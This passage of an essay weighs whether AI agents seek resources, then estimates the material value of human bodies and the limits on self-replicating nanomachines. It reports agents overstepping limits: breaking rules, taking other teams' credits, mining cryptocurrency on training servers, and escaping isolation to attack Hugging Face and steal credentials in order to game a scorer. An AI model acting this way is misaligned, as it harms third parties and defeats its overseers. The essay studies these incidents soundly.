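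Differences between the versions help explain why. The table gives the number of shortcuts in each group of 210 runs, with some counts calculated from the percentage differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Situation | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
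| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official route fails | 37 |

Agents mostly broke the rules when they could not finish the job otherwise. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. They almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, even though they were allowed to, so they weren't just trying every available option. In 83 cases the records clearly supported the interpretation that the agent took the shortcut to complete the task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first.

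The models also behaved very differently. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In the budget job, the official route was blocked and the team was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, which was only as much as the job needed. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, so a capable agent with a goal doesn't always take what would help it.

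Small changes to the rules also helped. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs that had produced the most shortcuts. When the official route failed, agents took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The samples were small, the jobs were short, and no real people were involved. An agent might behave differently over a week.

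### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained an agent called ROME. One morning, the firewall protecting their training servers raised a burst of alerts about attempts to reach internal systems and about traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins by performing long calculations.

The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, at times when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency, and on one occasion it had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. The agent hadn't been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them.

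This superficially resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which steals money and computing power to win more games, but the team's account of the incident doesn't identify what the agent stood to gain from the coins. The team calls the episodes "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, although "instrumental" implies a means to some end. The account also doesn't give the number of times mining occurred or describe the agent trying to spend anything.

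ROME might have reproduced cryptocurrency-mining code without having any use for the proceeds. During reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions, some of them pointless, and code for mining on other people's machines is easy to find online. This explanation is a guess, as is the idea that ROME was saving up coins. The owner loses the same computing power either way, but only an agent with a use for the coins would have a reason to keep taking more.

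### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings in late August, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

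The most detailed account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The benchmark's developers estimate that perhaps 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into this way, and agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

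The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden text without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and got into private records and code there. According to METR, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

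METR used other AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or login credentials. The scorer was the main motive for about 60. These numbers are rough, because METR had no time to check the classifications in detail and the model that did the analysis was one of the two involved in the attack. The general picture is still fairly convincing, because the agents discussed the scorer constantly in their messages.

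This attack is a useful real example for the claim that AI might harm people without hating them. Hugging Face was not the target of the test, and METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted to hurt it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines. The agents therefore weren't all strictly indifferent, but METR found that their concerns rarely changed what they did, and it found none that tried to alert a human.

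The incident gives less support to the claim that AI would compete with people for resources. The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to get information, and the owner of copied information still has it. However, they also used other people's computers along the way, including one that a customer was renting from a cloud company.

### Resource-seeking or shortcuts

These episodes could be early signs of the resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They could also be shortcuts that agents take to finish a particular task, because training rewarded success and the test had no honest solution.

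The second reading fits most of the evidence. Agents in the office jobs usually broke rules after the official route failed, and the trouble at Hugging Face began with impossible tasks. Some earlier dramatic results also looked weaker after someone examined the test design. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but later analysis traced much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

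The Hugging Face agents also didn't protect themselves in the way the theory predicts. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, to learn something useful for the others. These agents often thought they had little left to lose, but one gave up a very large remaining budget after others pressed it to.

Yet an AI taking a shortcut can still be seeking resources. Bostrom's argument requires only that an AI take resources when they would help, not that it value them for their own sake. METR reports that agents attacking Hugging Face often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. By 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out, agents had also gone back to attacking OpenAI's own software repository. They obtained administrator credentials for it, though METR doesn't know whether they used them. This behaviour begins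 to look like gathering resources that could serve many purposes.

None of these cases establishes that an AI system would keep seeking resources after its task was done. GLM-5.1 stopped at 500 credits, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score. ROME is the hardest case to explain as a shortcut to finishing a task, since its tasks didn't require the mining at all, but too little is known about it to support a firm conclusion.

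An experiment could test directly whether agents seek resources in general. Researchers could give agents tasks they can finish honestly, leave spare computing power or credits within reach, and tell them that more work of an unknown kind will follow. If agents with quite different goals kept accumulating far more than their current task needed, even after finishing it, that would be good evidence of general resource-seeking. If they took only what a blocked task required, and stopped when they had an approved way to report the problem, the case that they take resources only as a shortcut to finishing a task would be much stronger. The office jobs are the closest existing test, and agents doing them took a permitted but useless shortcut once in 210 runs. But those jobs were short and gave an agent little reason to save anything for later.

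How training produced the behaviour was outside the scope of METR's investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to rerun the models in similar situations, search the training data for similar incidents, and retrain with parts of the data removed to see what changes. If the attacks disappeared once training no longer rewarded cheating on impossible tasks, developers would have a specific fault to fix. Attacks that persisted under many kinds of training would be much harder to blame on the design of one test.

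## What bodies, living things and infrastructure are worth as material

The agents that broke into other people's systems were after information and computing power, whereas Yudkowsky's line is about the matter in and around people. What an AI would gain from that matter depends on how much there is, how much energy it holds and what the AI could build from it. Scientists have estimated most of these quantities, mainly for reasons unrelated to AI.

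### The inventory by mass

All human bodies together weigh about 390 million tonnes, or roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kg, according to Scientific American's *All of Humanity Weighs Six Times as Much as All Wild Mammals*. Eight billion people averaging 50 kg, children included, would weigh about the same.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes and people 0.06 billion, or about one part in 9,000 of the total. The paper measures carbon rather than weight because the amount of carbon in an organism doesn't depend on how much water it holds. The total could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7.

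That is half the 1,100 billion tonnes that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas used in 2000 for the carbon in living things. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, is still the most detailed study of grey goo. The newer figure is probably better because it draws on national forest surveys and satellite measurements that mostly replaced higher estimates. Any result that depends on Freitas's total, such as the mass of replicators that living things could supply, should therefore be about half as large.

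Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, and water roughly doubles the weight again. *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) found that the buildings, roads, machines and other human-made objects still in use weighed about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg in 2020, roughly the same as the dry weight of all life. People made nearly all of this from rock and minerals, and they add about 30 billion tonnes a year, or the weight of the entire human population about every five days.

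| Stock | Mass in kg | Compared with all human bodies |
|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Metals in use | 4 × 10¹³ | 100 times |
| Everything people have built | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2,800 times |
| All living things, including water | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 5,500 times |
| The Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 15 trillion times |

An AI seeking only more matter would gain almost nothing from people. A cubic kilometre of rock weighs about seven times as much as everyone alive and, unlike people, can't flee.

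### The inventory by energy

Unlike rock, living matter can be burned for energy. Freitas estimates that each kilogram could yield about 10 million joules of chemical energy. At that rate, all human bodies together would hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules of sunlight every second, so it receives that much energy in about 23 seconds. About half of that sunlight reaches the ground, where the same amount of energy arrives in under a minute.

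The same calculation for all living things gives about 2.2 × 10²² joules, equal to the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day and a half. Freitas's larger estimate of the mass of life raises that to a little over three days.

Sunlight is a demanding standard because nobody captures more than a small fraction of it. Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Delineating the technosphere*, estimate that human technology uses about 20 trillion watts. The table shows how long each energy supply would take to provide the energy stored in bodies and in all life.

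| Energy supply | Time to match all human bodies | Time to match all living things |
|---|---|---|
| Human technology today | 2.3 days | 35 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 23 seconds | 35 hours |
| The Sun's whole output | 10 billionths of a second | 0.06 thousandths of a second |

The living world would be a large reserve of fuel for an AI limited to roughly today's power supply, but worth almost nothing to one with a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical set of collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light. Human bodies are a poor source of energy in either case, since one 50 kg person holds about as much energy as 15 litres of petrol.

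### Soares on harvesting both

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could have reason to consume forests and people even if it had access to the Sun. He applies his earlier argument with Benson-Tilsen to living things. The AI "can just harvest both" the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it uses to harvest it.

Soares adds that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. He warns that he is quoting from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years, but Freitas's figures support his estimate, at least on land. A square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, which holds about 10⁸ joules. Visible sunlight on a cloudless day delivers at most about 10⁷ joules to that area in eight hours. The newer census gives a similar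 mass, since its 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land works out at about 13 kg of living matter per square metre, including water.

The oceans cover 71% of the planet but hold only about 6 billion tonnes of living carbon. The energy stored in the life under a square metre of ocean is less than a tenth of what sunlight delivers to that area in a day, so an AI would get more energy from putting a solar panel there than from catching the fish.

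Even on land, an AI would get more energy from solar panels than from burning a forest, which it could do only once. A solar panel converts perhaps a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity, and a power station converts about a third of the heat from burning wood. On those assumptions, a panel would take a little over two weeks to generate as much electricity as burning the wood from the land it covers, and it would keep generating for decades.

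Soares thinks the extra energy would still be worth having because it would let the AI start sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that launched its probes earlier could get to a few more of them. But an AI that already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would gain only a day or two from the extra energy, or three days on Freitas's figures. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related objection in the comments on Soares's post. He accepted that burning the biosphere would let an AI develop slightly faster, but called this "a rounding error" compared with the time it could save by industrialising without keeping the Earth fit for people.

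Soares's test is a good guide to whether an indifferent AI would eventually use the biosphere, but it gives little indication of when. An AI with few machines would first use them where they gained the most, perhaps on a solar farm, and turn to the forest later.

People would be a low-priority source of material for an AI. Plants hold about 7,500 times as much carbon as people do, and about 70% of plant matter is stems and trunks, so an AI that wanted biomass would mostly cut down trees. Trees are also easier to collect. To get the energy of 15 litres of petrol from a person, the AI would have to find and overpower someone who could hide or shoot back, then dry out a body that is mostly water. If people had already died of something else, collecting their bodies might yield more energy than it used, but that energy wouldn't explain why they died.

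### Why carbon is in bodies and metal is in rocks

Some writers on nanotechnology care more about which elements a material contains than about how much of it there is. Freitas's figures show that a human body and the Earth's crust differ sharply in composition by weight.

| Element | Human body | Earth's crust |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 22.9% | 0.032% |
| Nitrogen | 1.3% | 0.0046% |
| Silicon | 0.026% | 27.7% |
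| Aluminium | 0.00001% | 8.1% |
| Titanium | almost none | 0.44% |

Plants take dilute carbon dioxide from the air and use sunlight to turn it into sugar and wood, which hold concentrated carbon and stored energy. Animals get their carbon by eating plants or one another. Silicon and aluminium are far more common than carbon in the ground, but they sit in minerals that barely dissolve in water, and most organisms need little or none of either.

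The difference matters because the classic designs for molecular machines are made mostly of carbon in diamond-like structures. Freitas writes that biomass would be "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy" to replicators built this way. Ordinary rock would be much less useful because it contains little carbon and provides little energy. Its natural radioactivity gives off less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current designs for such machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

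This is the best case for the claim that an AI would want the atoms in living things, and it fits the scenario in Yudkowsky's chapter, where the AI already has molecular nanotechnology. Even so, people would be a minor source of carbon. The air holds about as much carbon as all life does on the newer count, and the oceans hold about 70 times as much in dissolved form. That carbon has already combined with oxygen, so an AI would have to spend energy to turn it into diamond, as a plant does to turn it into wood. Coal still contains its chemical energy, and Freitas puts the world's coal at 10 to 20 trillion tonnes of carbon. Even the lower figure is more than 150,000 times the carbon in people's bodies, and mines already exist to extract it.

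An AI with today's technology would have even less use for bodies. It would need silicon for chips, copper for wiring, and steel and aluminium for almost everything else. Freitas similarly argues that nanomachines built from aluminium or titanium compounds would be less of a direct threat to life because life contains so little of either metal.

Soares's comparison with cows also suggests that human bodies wouldn't become valuable as material until an AI could rearrange matter on a very small scale. He says one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts is that nobody can yet reassemble the parts into something more useful than a cow.

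### What an AI would want first

Most of what people have built is no more useful as raw material than rock. Visual Capitalist lists the human-made mass in 2020 as including 549 billion tonnes of concrete, 386 billion of loose sand and gravel, 92 billion of bricks and 65 billion of asphalt. Metals make up 39 billion tonnes, about 3% of the total.

Those metals still weigh about 100 times as much as all human bodies, and people have already done the hardest part of producing them, which is separating them from ore. This takes a lot of heat because most metals in ore are combined with oxygen or sulphur. On typical figures for steelmaking, melting scrap instead of starting from ore saves at least 10 million joules per kilogram, about as much energy as a kilogram of human body would yield as fuel. If other metals are roughly comparable to steel, reusing the world's metal would save at least 100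 times as much energy as burning all human bodies would yield.

Working machines are worth much more than scrap. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that everything movable, from ships to furniture, weighs about 17 billion tonnes. Manufacturing machinery makes up about 2 billion tonnes of that, and devices that store, process or display information about 1 billion. Many of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more. They also point out that mass is a poor guide to usefulness. All the world's aircraft together weigh only about 2 million tonnes, or half a per cent of the weight of all people.

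Chip factories are an extreme example of infrastructure that is worth more in use than as material. An AI could get silicon from sand, but it would have much more trouble replacing the factory, whose machines took specialists decades to develop and come from suppliers in many countries. An AI that needed more computing power would therefore have strong reason to take control of the factory, along with a power station to run the chips, and to keep both intact.

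Galbraith and colleagues compare such equipment to a catalyst, because it speeds up production without being used up. They express the rate at which people produce something as

output rate = A × N × T × ε

where A is the time each person spends on the activity, N is the number of people, T is the mass of the equipment that helps and ε covers everything else that affects efficiency. If T doubles and the rest stays the same, output doubles too. An AI that took over existing equipment would start with a large T, which someone starting from ore would need years to build up.

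But the terms multiply, so if N is zero, output is zero. The equation describes an economy that people run, and good enough robots could replace both A and N. Until they did, a technician would be worth far more to the AI alive and working than for the energy in their body, which is equivalent to 15 litres of petrol.

### Which reading survives

Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could use your atoms for something else is literally true, and an AI with advanced enough machines might find even human bodies worth collecting. But this is a weak explanation of why people would die. Bodies are a minute part of the available material, and an AI would probably want the things that keep people alive long before it could make much use of their atoms.

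The carbon figures give some support to the copying claim, but only for machines built mostly of carbon. Such machines could get far more carbon from trees than from people.

The habitat claim is the strongest, because people can't live without the things an AI would want early. According to Galbraith and colleagues, no more than a few million people could have food, drinking water or shelter without human-made buildings, machines and infrastructure. More than 8 billion people are alive now, so losing all of it would kill over 99.9% of them, even if the AI used no bodies as material.

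An AI would have to take nearly everything to cause deaths on that scale, and the inventory gives no reason to think it would run short of raw matter. Working equipment and existing power supplies would be scarce instead. If an AI diverted a city's electricity to its own computers, the city's water pumps and hospitals would stop working.

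## Machines that build copies of themselves

The carbon in living things would be worth most to a machine that could use it to build more machines like itself. Bacteria already do something similar. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how an artificial machine could build copies of itself.

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a store of spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine follows the instructions to collect parts and assemble a second machine. It then copies the tape and gives the copy to the new machine, which can start building a third. Because the machine copies the tape directly instead of building it from instructions, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on for ever. Biologists discovered a few years later that living cells follow and copy DNA in much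 the same way. An error in copying the tape would pass to later generations, so machines like this could in principle evolve.

A machine can copy itself much more easily if it has a store of spare parts. Outdoors, it would have to make every part from whatever it found and find its own energy. When NASA studied self-copying factories for the Moon in 1980, the designers thought it might be more practical to send the computer chips from Earth than to make them there.

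### Drexler's warning

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed much smaller replicators called molecular assemblers, which could build objects, including other assemblers, by placing molecules with atomic precision. In his example, an assembler in a bottle of suitable chemicals copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are 68 billion. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals didn't run out long before then.

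Drexler warned about replicators tough enough to live on what they found outdoors, unlike assemblers that need special chemicals and are harmless outside their bottle. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called such replicators "grey goo", though they needn't be grey or gooey. He chose the name to make the point that a replicator could out-compete every living thing and still be less inspiring than crabgrass.

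In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear of grey goo in an essay for *Wired*, and Freitas responded by calculating how fast the goo could spread.

### The two-hour calculation

Freitas begins with replicators that have food all around them and nothing to slow them down. Their total mass after a time t is

M(t) = M0 exp(t/τ)

where M0 is the mass of the first replicator and τ is the time a replicator takes to build its own weight in new machinery. The formula assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is ready, so the total mass doubles every 0.69τ.

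The first replicator has two robotic arms and a very simple computer. It consists of about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. Each arm can place about a million molecules a second, and Freitas estimates that τ, the time in which the replicators' total mass grows by a factor of e, could be as short as 100 seconds. The carbon in living things limits that mass to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, which is 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 76, so the replicators would use up the carbon in 76τ, or a little over two hours if τ is 100 seconds.

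Using the newer census of life, which found half as much carbon, would shorten this time by only 70 seconds. The value of τ matters far more. Drexler calculated that a general-purpose molecular factory could make its own weight in about 1,000 seconds, and at that rate the process would take 21 hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to reproduce and can digest only certain foods. A τ of 100 seconds therefore assumes a machine that copies itself about ten times faster than any living thing and can consume a much wider range of materials.

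### Distance, sulphur and energy

How fast replicators could consume forests depends partly on how fast they spread. Freitas assumes they drift at about 10 metres a second, roughly the speed of the wind. At that speed they would cover the planet in about a month from a single starting point, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, or 40 minutes from a million. Covering it within the time given by the two-hour calculation would take about 90,000 sites. Distance would therefore greatly slow an accidental release, but it would hardly slow someone who could first scatter the replicators by aircraft.

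A shortage of sulphur could also slow replication. The designs Freitas examined contain about 4–8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he uses to represent living matter, contains 0.2%. A replicator might therefore have to process about 41 kg of living matter for each kilogram of new machinery, and take up to 41 times as long to copy itself. At that rate, τ would be 4,100 seconds and the two hours would become three and a half days. Living things don't contain enough sulphur for the full mass of replicators, so the rest would have to come from soil or rock. But the designs were early sketches, and a better one might need less sulphur or none.

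Energy is a harder problem. Diamond stores more chemical energy than wood, so machines made of diamond-like material would have to burn some of the matter they consumed to build with the rest. Freitas doubts that chemical energy alone could turn all the carbon in living things into replicators. The leftover carbon might escape into the air as carbon dioxide. Oxygen wouldn't run short, since burning all living matter would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

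Freitas thinks the highest near-term risk comes from much simpler replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material. His main example is replicators that consume the rubber in tyres and the tar in asphalt, because vehicles would carry them from road to road. Such replicators would threaten infrastructure long before human bodies.

### The heat limit

These replicators would give off heat as they worked, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Drexler estimated that making carbon-rich structures by readily foreseeable methods would release about 100 million joules per kilogram of product. A kilogram of replicators that builds its own weight every 100 seconds would therefore give off about a million watts.

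By Freitas's figures, the Earth's surface would radiate about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts at a temperature of 300 K, or 27°C. Sunlight already supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. This leaves about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators, some 2,500 times the power that human technology uses today. If they used a million watts per kilogram, they would reach this limit when they weighed 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of Freitas's figure for all living matter. In the two-hour scenario, this happens after about an hour and 50 minutes.

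From then on, the replicators can't give off more total heat without pushing the temperature above 300 K. When their number doubles, each has to work half as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. About 17 doublings remain. Freitas estimates that the last would take nearly four months and the others together about as long, for a total of about seven months.

The process takes longer if the temperature limit is lower. Freitas's model ignores greenhouse gases, so its temperature for the Earth without replicators is 281 K. If the replicators warm the Earth by only 4°C, close to the warming he thought climate scientists would notice immediately, the process takes about 20 months. The table gives his estimates of how long the final doubling would take, converted from seconds.

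| Surface temperature | 0.1 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 100 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 8 weeks | 20 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

The times in the last column look too long, even on Freitas's own assumptions. He applies the 100 MJ to every kilogram of living matter, but Drexler's estimate was for every kilogram of product, and the finished replicators would weigh only 23% as much as the life they replaced. Building them would release about 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to Freitas's figure for burning all living matter. The planet could radiate this extra heat in under four weeks at 300 K, or in about four and a half months with only 4°C of warming. The newer estimate of living carbon would halve both of these times.

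The assumptions that matter most are therefore the energy released per kilogram and the temperature limit. The copying time, τ, hardly matters once heat is the constraint. Replicators that copied themselves ten times more slowly would still reach the 300 K limit within a day, and the weeks or months of work after that would take just as long. The 300 K limit is itself an assumption, since replicators could keep working above it. Freitas suggests that the first serious obstacle might be the boiling point of water. If temperatures came close to 100°C, people would die long before the process finished.

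### Finney's criticism

The programmer Hal Finney objected to the paper soon after it appeared. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) calls the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes the replicators are trying to take over the living world unnoticed. People would notice the loss of New York even if the planet had warmed by less than four degrees.

Finney also thinks 100 MJ per kilogram is too pessimistic about the technology. Drexler gave that figure for machines whose designers weren't trying to save energy, but someone who wanted stealthy replicators would try hard to save it. Green plants use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory. Finney points out that at 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months shrink to about three weeks.

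Finney's last complaint is that Freitas treats detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. Freitas argues that defenders could build machines in advance that wouldn't have to copy themselves while fighting, and that wrecking a complex machine would be easier than building one. He describes a defence in which 10²¹ microscopic robots visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney points out that this gives the defenders some of the most advanced technology imaginable, while the attackers' machines are less efficient than a plant.

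Joy also objected that a shield of this kind looked so dangerous that he couldn't imagine anyone deploying it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Freitas and his co-author Ralph Merkle reply that a ban on all such research would probably fail, and would mainly hold back the people working on defences. They favour banning only the most dangerous kinds of replicator.

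Finney's argument seems stronger. Freitas shows that grey goo would take longer than two hours and would be hard to miss, but an early warning helps only people who already have the means to respond. If an AI developed this technology before anyone else, defensive robots would not exist yet.

### Killing people without using their carbon

The heat limit restricts how fast replicators could convert the living world, but killing everyone would be a much smaller task. Freitas describes a two-stage attack, which he calls "Build/Destroy", in which replicators copy themselves quietly until there are enough of them, then stop copying and attack. He calculates that microscopic robots weighing 0.06% as much as a person could kill that person in one second. Enough robots to kill everyone alive would weigh about 230,000 tonnes, roughly 1/200 of the mass at which heat would begin to slow their growth.

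In another of his scenarios, replicators float in the air. They take carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour, use sunlight for power, and copy themselves in about 46 minutes. If they start from a single replicator, they dim sunlight by 1% after 1.85 days and block all of it three and a half hours later. Growth then slows sharply because the replicators shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

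By the time this dust darkened the sky, it would weigh about 370 million tonnes, slightly less than all human bodies combined. It would starve people without taking any material from them, as in the habitat claim. Freitas's remedy is to drop nets of microscopic fibres through the whole atmosphere. In a follow-up, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) doesn't find the nets promising and says people had better hope that such replicators are impossible. They may well be, because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and most designs also need heavier elements.

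Freitas also considers replicators made from the silicon, aluminium and iron in rock. They would not need material from bodies or trees, which would only be obstacles. Running on sunlight, they would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on Earth, and by then they would have converted the top centimetre of all the land.

### Whether anyone could build an assembler

These calculations all assume that molecular assemblers can work. The best-known dispute about this was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. He also argued that they would be sticky, so an assembler often couldn't release an atom in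 the right place.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the two men's letters on whether such machines could work. Drexler replied that his assemblers would not have the fingers Smalley objected to. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they need water and can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He said that something like an enzyme that worked without water would require a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

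Drexler answered that machinery could replace water by holding molecules in place and keeping apart the ones that shouldn't react. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make up "a very, very short list".

By this stage Drexler and Smalley were disagreeing about the length of a list, and neither could settle that by argument. Smalley's objection is serious, because Drexler had specified the number of atoms in a robotic arm but not which atoms they were or how to assemble them. But Smalley said such machines could never exist, when he had shown only that the chemistry was unknown. Plenty of chemistry that was once unknown has turned out to be possible.

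Later sceptics, including the physicist Richard Jones, have worried more about whether tiny diamond-like machines would run properly once built. Heat makes molecules jostle constantly, and surfaces that small tend to stick together or rearrange themselves. By Freitas's own figures, heating a tiny force sensor from 300 K to 500 K would raise its rate of wrong readings from 0.2% to 3%. A replicator that has to place 70 million atoms must make very few errors or correct them as it goes.

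### The 2026 experiments

Researchers recently made the first real progress on Smalley's list. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Clarcia and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and joining carbon to carbon, one step at a time, to make chains. The team works at CBN Nano Technologies, which is owned by the Canadian Bank Note Company. The paper's co-authors include Freitas and Merkle, who had argued for the idea for decades.

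The experiment avoids the sticky-finger problem by using the silicon's bond with the carbon to release the carbon from the tool. The carbon pair starts out as part of the tool, which is itself a molecule (Future Timeline, 2026). When the tool touches a prepared site, the carbon bonds to the silicon, and when the tool pulls away, its own link to the carbon breaks.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the group has also removed selected hydrogen and silicon atoms from surfaces. A biography of a CBN scientist in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* describes the work as the first demonstration of both removing and adding atoms in this way. That is the company's own view, but even on a cautious reading, the work weakens Smalley's claim that the problems were fundamental.

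The experiments are still very far from a replicator. The forum post *Teaching Atoms to Bond* notes that most of the work took place at 4 K, just above absolute zero, in an ultra-high vacuum and on perfectly clean silicon. Practical manufacturing would need tools that work much faster, at room temperature and on other materials. Grey goo would also have to make its own tools and break down leaves and soil for materials, and none of these experiments attempts either. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out to design and eventually build such a factory, says that the first comprehensive description of a route to one appeared only in 2025.

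### Factories instead of goo

Drexler himself lost interest in grey goo. In a 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle quote, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory with its machinery fixed in place can do the same work more efficiently, and it can't move about, live on natural materials or evolve.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an earlier design by Drexler for a factory like this. Small organic molecules enter in a prepared solution, and ten stages of progressively larger machines join them into larger and larger parts. After about an hour, the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram. The factory stops if it loses its supply of solution or power.

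To survive outdoors, a replicator would need abilities that such a factory lacks. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a list of five that grey goo would need: moving around, protecting itself from sunlight and chemicals, carrying complete blueprints and a computer to read them, digesting whatever it found, and building new machinery from the results. Nobody would combine all five in one tiny device by accident. The same passage says that grey goo would have almost no military or commercial value, though someone might use it for blackmail.

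Drexler calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*. In a later foreword to *Engines of Creation*, he blames a misreading of the book for making molecular manufacturing a taboo subject in the United States for a decade.

Drexler's case against accidents is convincing. It is less reassuring about an AI that meant to cause harm or didn't mind causing it, since a lack of commercial value would deter such an AI less than it deters companies. Drexler told Smalley that molecular factories could still make more molecular factories, so someone with enough solution and power could double their number repeatedly. An AI in charge of them could grow quickly without releasing any grey goo. However, it would need to keep the factories supplied, and people could try to cut off those supplies.

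### What an AI would copy

An AI that made "copies of itself" could be copying its software, its hardware or the factories that make its hardware. Copying software is the easiest, and it is the only kind tested in self-replication tests on present models. It is like copying the instruction tape in von Neumann's self-replicating machine without building a new machine to read it.

An AI could make thousands of copies of its software in an afternoon and still be unable to replace a broken chip. Copying its hardware means making more processors, and copying the factories means building everything needed to produce them. Only copying the factories would free the AI from depending on existing industry.

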